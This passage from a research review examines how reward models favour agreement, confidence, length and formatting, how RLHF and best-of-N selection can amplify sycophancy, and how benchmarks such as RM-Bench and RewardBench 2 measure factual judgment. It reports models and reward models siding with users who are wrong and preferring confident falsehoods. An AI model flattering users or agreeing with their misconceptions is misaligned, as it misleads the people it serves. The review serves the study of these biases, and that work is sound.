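The small gap in Community Alignment may come from how its creators collected it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn how values differ between people, so in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* they had a model write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Answers that differ in values may agree with the user equally, and 70% of the pairs were tied on agreeability. Ties don't explain the whole difference, because without them the more agreeable answer still won only 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other datasets.

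Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that agreement will win more often when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because a rater who shares the misconception in the prompt will think the agreeing answer is correct. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they had by far the largest gap on invalid moral claims. That fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. A proper test would have users and independent raters judge the same answers.

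In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied people rating their own conversations. About 400 participants either discussed contested policies or got feedback on emails they had written, using one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to prioritize accuracy over agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

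Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the default. Disagreement therefore seems to lower approval, while making a model more agreeable than it already is seems to add little. The conversations were mostly about opinions and wording, so the ratings don't show how people react when a model corrects a plain factual error.

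Raters may prefer some answers partly for their warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. An answer can sympathise with a user and still correct them, so a preference for warmth need not conflict with truth, but it becomes a problem if the reward model cannot separate warmth from agreement.

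### How agreement enters the score

A reward model could learn to favour agreement even from raters who never make a mistake. Suppose users are right in 80% of comparisons and raters always choose the true answer. The agreeing answer then wins 80% of the time. A reward model that could detect agreement but not check facts would best fit these choices by scoring agreeing answers about 1.4 points higher. It would then score the false answer higher whenever the user was wrong. Real reward models encode many facts, so the effect should be weaker in them, and strongest on questions whose answers they don't encode.

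A reward model could learn to favour agreement from prompts where the user was right, and then favour it where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not train any models on the data, so they can't say how large the effect is. It would not arise in the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, where a reward model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern of preferences. In that case, the scores for answers to a prompt containing a false belief depend only on how raters judged answers to that prompt. Real reward models have to generalise from one prompt to another, so the preference for agreement could carry over.

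When language models replace human raters, their grading instructions can also encourage sycophancy. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony instructed the grader to avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model against rubrics that emphasised each of 20 values and against rubrics that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.9% with rubrics that favoured their opposites. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values. However, the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random gave effects in both directions.

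Once agreement has a higher score, optimisation can magnify a small advantage. Shapira and colleagues start from a standard result about RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original policy. The ideal trained policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training pursues the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When β is small, the share of agreeing answers changes by approximately

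β × p × (1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

where p is the original share of agreeing answers. The sign of the score gap decides whether sycophancy rises or falls. If the policy almost never agrees with false claims to begin with, p is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.24 points higher than every correcting one, the advantage that corresponds to a 56% preference. If the policy initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and β is 5, the rate rises to about 46% under the full formula. A preference that is barely noticeable in one comparison can therefore change a policy's behaviour a great deal.

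The researchers then measured the gap in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The two sets of answers may have differed in length or confidence, so agreement may not account for the whole gap.

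This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against the Claude 2 reward model. In best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, increasing N made the selected answers less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user suggested or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the policy became more likely to repeat mistakes about poems, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it. Optimising against the same reward model can increase or reduce agreement with users, depending on the prompts and on the answers the policy already tends to give.

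The researchers also added a request for truthful answers, and a promise to comply, to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. With this addition, the model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. Nobody had retrained it, so it must already have been able to distinguish some sycophantic answers from truthful ones, but its ordinary score gave that distinction too little weight.

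A harder test used a model instructed to be sycophantic. For each of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model chose one of 4,096 answers from that model, a few of which might refute the misconception anyway. About 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a selector that always chose a truthful answer when there was one. So a truthful answer was available for about three quarters of these misconceptions, and the reward model did not choose one in around two thirds of those cases. This is a demanding standard, because a single truthful answer may have had to outscore thousands of persuasive falsehoods. Averaged over all difficulty levels, selection still made truthful answers more common.

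A reward model's preference for agreement may not be the main reason assistants are sycophantic. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracked three small open models through training, using three tests of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

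Yang and colleagues found that preferred answers were more sycophantic than rejected ones in all three models' training data, as measured by an internal direction in each model associated with agreeing with users. The effect of this preference on the models' behaviour was modest and inconsistent. The three models learned from preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and two of the three tests had no right answers. Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so some of the sycophancy the three models showed before their own preference training may have come from earlier human ratings.

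## Which surface features still move reward model scores?

Reward models still give higher scores to answers that sound certain or agree with the user, often by enough to put a wrong answer above a right one. The effect of length now varies between models, because developers trained newer ones not to favour long answers, and some of those penalise length. Some of these biases come from the raters, while others arise during training or come from the language model that the reward model was built from.

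### Changing one feature at a time

It is hard to tell just by reading an answer which features raised its reward model score. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, showed GPT-4o pairs of answers that a reward model had scored and asked it which behaviours explained the higher score. They tested each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removing it from the higher-scored one. With FsfairX, an open reward model, adding the behaviour raised the score only 46% of the time, and both tests succeeded for 36% of the suggestions. A model they trained on the results of such tests reached 48%.

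Some of those suggestions may have been right and failed because of the editing, since a rewrite usually changes more than the experimenter wants. The quantity to measure is the average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments. It is the average change in score when an answer gains a feature and stays the same in every other way:

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here R is the score, x is the prompt, y(1) is the answer with the feature and y(0) is the same answer without it. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, so the experimenter has to produce the other.

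RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues tested on misspelled film reviews, compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that side effects such as corrected spelling cancel out. One review began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began with a consonant and scored −5.6, so the vowel seemed to have lowered the score by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites showed no effect from the vowel.

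RATE also estimates how much lengthening short answers raises their scores and how much shortening long answers lowers them, separately. These effects need not be the same size, and a single average would combine them.

Reber and colleagues also tested several leading reward models on film reviews, explanations and general requests. Plain comparisons of average scores gave much larger effects for length and complexity than RATE did. They suggest that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of this method. Long answers in a dataset often contain more useful material, and a plain comparison counts the effect of that material as an effect of length.

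Experimenters can change some features without a rewriter. They can put a fixed phrase in front of an answer, append a confidence rating or delete the bold type, so they know exactly which characters differ. The evidence on confidence and formatting is therefore cleaner than the evidence on length or jargon.

### Length

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. The oldest, from 2023, uses DeBERTa, a small language model. Another is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The other three are Skywork models that share a training procedure but start from different language models. One of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

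To test the effect of length, the researchers used school maths problems, because a solution can be lengthened without changing its answer. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and they picked one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The researchers checked whether the reward model scored the original correct solution above the incorrect one, and whether it did the same for the expanded version.

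The table also shows how much accuracy drops when the correct answer is hedged and how often the model agrees with a user who is wrong, both discussed below.

| Reward model | Accuracy, ordinary length | Accuracy, expanded | Drop when hedged (points) | Sides with wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
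| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. It did well on the expanded solutions only because the correct one was always longer. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

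A wrong solution to a school maths problem is worse than a padded one, though a reader could reasonably dislike the padding. The expanded solutions may also have had other faults. Fein and colleagues describe checking only the original solutions, and they did not use a second rewrite to cancel the side effects of the first.

On more varied prompts, the same newer models tend to score longer answers higher. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and was 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations mix different prompts and answers of different quality, a kind of comparison RATE was meant to replace. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the newer models' correlations ranged only from −0.06 to +0.13.

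Other recent reward models still score longer answers higher when an experiment isolates length. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE on answers to one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset scored the lengthened version higher in 60.1% of cases on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. A reward model may therefore favour long answers, penalise them, or do either depending on the task, so developers have to test each one.

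### Hedging and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first reported that reward models favour stated confidence, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They asked language models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Models trained on preferences mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models gave a wider range of ratings. The researchers suspected that reward models were the cause.

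To test this, they took answers from RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, and added a random confidence rating to each answer, once from 7 to 10 and once from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the version with the high rating higher, for both preferred and rejected answers. When they gave the preferred answer a low rating and the rejected answer a high one, the rejected answer got the higher score far more often than before.

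Fein and colleagues replaced the number with an ordinary hedging phrase. When they hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 46.3% of the time, slightly below chance. When both answers were wrong, it chose the hedged one 2.4% of the time. The one exception among the individual datasets was PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, where the AllenAI model chose the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

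On MMLU questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred direct answers to hedged ones almost regardless of whether it could tell which answer was right. It preferred the direct form of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it ranked the options correctly and 98.6% of the time when it ranked them incorrectly. A policy trained on such scores would learn to stop hedging on all questions, including those it is likely to get wrong.

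Leng and colleagues trained a reward model to favour high stated confidence on preferred answers and low stated confidence on rejected ones. When they trained a Llama policy against it, the policy's stated confidence on school maths problems matched its accuracy more closely. Calibration error fell by 6.4 points on a standard measure, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. However, their labels record which answer was preferred, not which was correct, so where raters prefer a convincing falsehood, this method would teach the reward model to favour high confidence in it.

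### Agreement, position and model style

To test whether agreeing with the user affects an answer's score, Fein and colleagues added a line to the user's message saying "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. The candidate answers did not change, so any change in their ranking must have come from the user's stated belief. They used only questions where the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user offered no opinion.

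Every reward model often sided with users who were wrong, at rates ranging from 23.7% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63.3% for DeBERTa. DeBERTa agreed with users about as often when they were right (60.2%) as when they were wrong. The AllenAI model agreed with 99.6% of correct users and 58.3% of incorrect ones, so it responded to correctness but gave too much weight to the user's opinion.

How often reward models favoured a user's wrong answer depended heavily on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B did so 11.7% of the time on PlausibleQA and 51.0% of the time on multiple-choice maths. Uncertainty about the answer can't justify the higher rates, but favouring the user's answer might be reasonable when the correct option had received the highest score by only a small margin, because a user's opinion is some evidence about the answer.

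The order of the options in a question also affected scores. DeBERTa scored an option higher when it was listed last, while the four newer models tended to score an option higher when it was listed first. In one format, moving the correct option between first and last place changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24 points on maths problems but by less than 2 points on MMLU. People rarely use reward models to grade multiple-choice questions, so option order matters less in practice than the preferences for confidence and agreement.

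Reward models may also give higher scores to text written in the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under the median of nine others, and correlated this with the text's reward model score. The average absolute correlation was about 0.1, and the highest correlation was 0.37. In all five reward models, the strongest positive correlation was with the style of Qwen2.5-7B, even though none of the five was built on that model. This part of the study did not change any text, so the reward models may have been responding to quality instead of style if Qwen2.5-7B assigns higher probabilities to good answers than the other models do.

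### Removing a feature from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without retraining. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and the final layer turns those into a score. The repair changes the activations just before that last step:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as "The answer is 12" with and without a hedge in front.
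2. Record the activations at the last token of each text.
3. Average the activations for the texts with the feature, do the same for those without it, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction p that stands for the feature.
4. For each new answer with activations h, subtract the part of h that lies along p, which is (p · h)p, and compute the score from what remains.

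Usually the final step is a weighted sum of the activations with weights w, and then the effect on the score is easy to work out:

new score = old score − (p · h)(w · p)

The first bracket measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and the second measures how many points the reward model gives per unit of it. The repair removes those points and anything else that lies along the same direction, so removing a feature that overlaps with useful information is risky.

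The table shows the results for length and hedging. The length gap is accuracy on expanded correct solutions minus accuracy on correct solutions of ordinary length. Ideally, the length and hedging measures would both be close to zero.

| Reward model | Length gap, before | Length gap, after | Hedging drop, before | Hedging drop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
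| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Removing a length direction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on expanded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. If expansion had lowered accuracy mainly by introducing mistakes, the removal should not have helped so much. DeBERTa's accuracy on the expanded solutions fell to 46.6%, which is about chance and reflects its real ability on these problems.

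The repair shrank the penalty for hedging and also tied it more closely to the model's accuracy. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the direct form of the correct answer above the hedged form 65.4% of the time when it ranked the options correctly, but only 33.7% of the time when it ranked them incorrectly. The model must already have contained some information about its own reliability, which the large bonus for directness had masked.

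Removing too much can destroy this kind of information. In another test, the researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred label correlated with whether the reward model was right. The full repair raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged.

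The repair for position was less complete. It greatly reduced DeBERTa's bias toward late options in multiple-choice questions but made no significant difference for some of the newer models.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed under any of these repairs. This is somewhat weak evidence that they did no harm, because length and formatting help predict which of the benchmark's answers are the rejected ones (*UNMASK*, 2026). Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems. The length repair raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models each changed by at most 0.2 points. Solutions as padded as those in the length experiment are probably rare among ordinary samples, so length bias seldom decided which solution the newer models chose.

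The same repair failed for agreement, removing most of the benefit of listening to users but almost none of the harm. Averaged over the four datasets, the rate at which the AllenAI model sided with wrong users fell only from 52% to 50%. On questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 82% of the time before the repair and 28% after.

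Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is a more complex bias than length and is entangled with signals the model needs. Simple classifiers trained on the activations gave further evidence. They separated verbose from concise answers almost perfectly in the four newer models, scoring at least 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were much worse at separating agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones, scoring from 0.49 to 0.77.

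These two tasks are not equivalent, because a classifier can recognise a verbose answer by detecting verbosity alone, but to recognise misplaced agreement it has to detect whether the user is right. The low scores therefore suggest that, once a reward model has processed an agreeing answer, its final activations contain little information about whether the answer is true, at least in a form that a simple classifier can read. Removing a single direction could not supply this information. The low scores may not mean that agreement itself is a complicated feature.

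### Which biases come from the raters?

A reward model can inherit a bias from raters who like a surface feature, or it can add its own by responding to the feature more strongly than the raters do, or in the opposite direction. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to show people and reward models the same pairs of responses that differ only in that feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features, with 100 pairs each. The reward models preferred the version with more structure 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. This preference looks inherited from the training data, where an answer with a list won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer had a list. The reward models' preference for flattering, agreeable wording was slightly weaker than people's, but LLM judges chose the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people.

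Reward models appear to add a bias toward jargon. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. In the training data, however, answers with jargon had won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer used it. Raters may have preferred those answers for the expertise that often comes with technical vocabulary, while the reward models learned to give some weight to the vocabulary itself.

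These people did not label the training data. With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points, so chance alone can't explain the gaps of about 26 points for jargon and length. For vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, but the judges were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

If a reward model favours a feature more than people do, retraining it on better-chosen pairs should bring it closer to people's judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues inserted each feature into the rejected answers in preference pairs, then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. Disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It fell by only 3 points for length, which could be chance. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and agreeable wording, also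 within the margin of error. Before retraining, the models favoured these two features no more than people did, so training against them probably lowered the scores of answers with those features too much.

It takes very little data to bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues first removed every answer containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset. They then added pairs that differed only in formatting and always labelled the formatted answer as better. They measured the effect on 200 test pairs for each feature, where an unbiased model would choose the formatted version 50% of the time.

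| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest amount was at most about 100 pairs. That number is less surprising given that nothing else in the data could contradict those pairs. The two answers in each pair differed only in formatting, and the formatted answer always won, so the best-fitting score for formatting had no upper limit. Ordinary data contains many pairs in which the formatted answer loses, so a few hundred biased labels would probably have a smaller effect there. But if a feature is rare in the training data, such as an unusual kind of hedge or citation, a few careless or like-minded raters could determine how the reward model scores it.

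In the first row of the table, the reward model slightly preferred bold type even though its training data contained none, so raters can't have taught it this preference directly. The preference may have come from the underlying language model or from some correlated feature of the remaining answers.

Christian and colleagues traced one difference between reward models to the language models they were built on. They compared how ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma scored words that psychologists associate with either individual achievement or relationships. The Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked relationship words higher. The probabilities that the original language models gave those words differed in the same way, before any preference training. When the researchers trained new reward models on identical data, the difference appeared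 again and was slow to fade as they added more data.

The three Skywork models in the study by Fein and colleagues share a training procedure, so comparing them gives a rough check of whether this extends to the biases that affect correctness. All three penalised expanded solutions and hedging, and sided with some users who were wrong. The rates varied, and those for siding with wrong users ranged from 24% to 43%. This suggests that the shared data and training largely set the direction of these biases, while the underlying model affects their strength. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model.

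The preference for confidence probably comes partly from human raters and partly from how reward models generalise. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers rated assertive texts slightly higher, so reward models inherit some of the preference. But choosing the direct version of an answer more than 98% of the time is a far stronger preference. Preference datasets also rarely contain numerical confidence ratings, as Leng and colleagues point out, so the models' response to those numbers must mostly be a generalisation from something else.

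Language models used as raters can pass on preferences that people don't have. In the datasets that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined, people and GPT-4 both favoured longer answers, bold type and lists, GPT-4 more strongly. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices would learn these preferences, which differ from those of the people it is meant to represent.

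Developers can also introduce biases when they try to remove others, as with the newer models' penalty for length. Another example is OffsetBias, a reward model fine-tuned from FsfairX on data designed to counteract several known biases. The preference for lists rose from 68.5% in FsfairX to 84% in OffsetBias because that data did not address formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this is a general risk, and that suppressing length can lead training to favor agreement and expressed confidence instead.

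## How well do reward models pick the correct answer when style is controlled?

When two answers share a style, reward models choose the correct one more often than chance. The best of those tested in 2024 did so about 75% of the time, but they often switched to the wrong answer when it was written in a more elaborate style. Newer reward models detect factual errors much better, but language models supplied the labels for the main test of this, so some of the agreement between the reward models and the labels may reflect shared mistakes.

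### Every answer in three styles

Early benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed this cue from its general, maths and coding questions by having GPT-4o write both the correct and incorrect answers.

For 183 general questions, the benchmark pairs an answer from GPT-4o with a version in which GPT-4o was prompted to insert a factual error. People checked that the original was right and the altered version wrong. For maths and code, the benchmark pairs one correct and one incorrect attempt at each problem, selected from many samples using answer keys and unit tests. A fourth part, on safety, checks whether a reward model favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

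One question asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so the error barely changed the score. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer wrong answer has a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

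GPT-4o then rewrote each answer. Its ordinary answers were detailed and used Markdown, which produces headings, lists and bold type. One rewrite removed the formatting, and another condensed the text to its main points. Each question therefore has three correct and three incorrect answers, which makes nine possible comparisons:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
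|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy averages the three comparisons where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Hard accuracy covers those where the wrong answer does, and normal accuracy covers those where the styles match. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of comparison. One that rewarded only length and formatting would get 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

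Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models. These are some of their results, averaged over the four subject areas:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Tulu 13B, trained on HH-RLHF | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| Tulu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

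The Skywork model had the highest overall average, 70.1%. (The paper's abstract gives 46.6% as the average performance of the best models, but that figure is this model's hard accuracy.) The 70.1% average overstates the model's factual judgment because it includes a score of 95.7% on safety. On general questions, maths and code alone, the model averaged 61.5%, and its hard accuracy was about 31%.

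On the general questions, the reward model chose the correct answer 80.0% of the time when the styles matched but only 33.9% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. So it could detect most of the planted errors, but style usually outweighed them. The effect of style also depends on the subject. From easy to hard, InternLM2-7B-Reward's accuracy was fairly steady on maths (75.5%, 71.6% and 67.0%) but fell from 92.7% to 20.0% on general questions.

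The two Tulu models in the table share a base model and had training sets of similar size, so the difference in their scores probably comes from the preferences they learned. The model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena's public website scored close to chance when styles matched and very badly when the wrong answer was more elaborate, which fits the evidence that public voters favour longer answers.

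A model can also have high hard accuracy because it favours short, plain answers. SOLAR, a chat model that scores an answer using the probabilities it assigns to the answer's words, did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests that it has this bias. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is therefore more informative than hard accuracy alone, especially now that some reward models penalise length.

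The style matching is also imperfect, because the incorrect detailed answers to general questions were about 16% longer than the correct ones. A reward model that favours length would be slightly biased towards the wrong answer even in a normal comparison. Liu and colleagues also describe checking the general answers before GPT-4o condensed them, and a summary could have left out the planted error. Both problems would lower accuracy, so the results may somewhat understate how well these models detected errors.

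Nemotron gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but its correctness scores for right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily in maths and code. They separated clearly only on safety. A score trained on correctness ratings therefore may not distinguish a subtly wrong answer from a right one.

### Finding the accurate answer among four

RewardBench 2 (2025) tests factuality with 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Each question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model must score the accurate answer highest. Random choice would succeed 25% of the time.

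Malik and colleagues collected answers from nine language models, sometimes telling them to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these labels to assemble sets of four answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest.

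These are some of the published scores. The general models are from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

| Evaluator | Kind | Factuality | Average of six areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | LLM judge | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| AllenAI's Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.1% |
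| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 73.3% | 75.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 69.9% | 73.1% |

The last row shows the model that led RM-Bench in 2024. Its successor has the same number of parameters and scores nearly 15 points higher on factuality, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to what newer reward models can do. Picking the best of four answers is also harder than picking the better of two. If a reward model's three comparisons were independent, it would have to win each about 95% of the time to succeed on 84.6% of the sets.

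However, the test does not match the styles of the four answers, and its labels rest on agreement between two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If both made the same factual error, a reward model that scored the true answer highest would lose points. Such judgments can also be unstable. The filter kept only sets where Claude had picked the answer labeled correct, yet Claude succeeded on only 73.3% of them when the benchmark tested it as a judge. This may be partly because the benchmark asked it to choose or rate the best answer, while the filter had asked for the most accurate one.

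Malik and colleagues also compared natural errors with induced errors, which models were told to make. Reward models did worst on sets with only natural errors, and the researchers suggest that reward models are good at detecting induced ones. One answer in the benchmark includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus" in Test cricket, which a language model would rarely write unless asked to make a mistake. A natural error is a claim that was probable under some language model, and a reward model built from a similar model may rate it highly too. If so, tests with induced errors, such as RM-Bench's general questions, overstate how well reward models catch mistakes in ordinary use.

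Labelling mistakes could also contribute to the difference. An answer written under instructions to include errors almost certainly contains one, but an ordinary answer is labelled inaccurate only because GPT-4o judged it so. More of the natural "errors" may therefore be true statements, which would make those sets harder for an evaluator that judges facts correctly. A smaller test with expert labels could settle this.

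The choice of training data has a large effect on factuality scores. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one trained on the Tulu data scored 75.4% on factuality, and the one trained on the Skywork data scored 62.5%. The Tulu dataset is more than three times as large, which may be enough to explain the gap. But the Tulu reward model also learned from GPT-4o's preferences, and GPT-4o was one of the two models that later labelled the test.

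RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects among answers much better than they predict its results in reinforcement learning. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to problems from standard tests, their average accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. Factuality was the area with the highest correlation. In reinforcement learning, one reward model with a benchmark score of 72.9% raised the policy's average test result only from 54.1 to 54.5, while another that scored 49.8% raised it to 60.2. The first came from a different line of models than the policy it trained, and Malik and colleagues found that such mismatches sharply reduced the gains.

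### Human preference and verified correctness

Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 benchmark, tests reward models' agreement with people separately from their ability to pick correct answers. One part uses human votes from Chatbot Arena. The other uses five standard tests, including MMLU's exam questions and the MATH competition problems, and checks whether the reward model favours answers that the tests count as correct.

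Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on both parts and found a correlation of 0.93 between the scores for predicting human preference and for finding correct answers. Three very weak models, which the researchers had deliberately trained on flipped preference labels, raise the correlation by stretching the range of scores. Among the other 14, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.63.

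Two of those 14 models scored almost the same on human preference (63.4% and 63.2%) but differed on correctness (58.8% and 64.6%). One of the deliberately spoiled models scored 62.2% on human preference, about the same as the good ones, but only 54.5% on correctness. A developer who looked only at agreement with human votes would not have noticed its low correctness.

Nikulkov (2026) reports a wider gap in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. Nikulkov trained standard reward models of several sizes on the same preference data, then tested them on held-out pairs from that data and on RewardBench 2.

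| Base model | Held-back preference pairs | RewardBench 2 factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5% | 72.6% |

From the smallest model to the largest, agreement with the preference labels rose by about three points and factuality by 32. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because one test offers two answers and the other four. The table also has only one model of each size. Still, the 8-billion-parameter model's results on the held-back pairs did little to indicate how poor it would be at finding factual errors. Most of those pairs can probably be decided without checking any facts.

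### What maths reward models look at

A reward model can choose the right solution to a maths problem without checking it as a mathematician would. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by changing parts of the input to four reward models. These models were trained on labels of correct and incorrect solutions instead of human preferences, so their scores are meant to be the probability that a solution is right.

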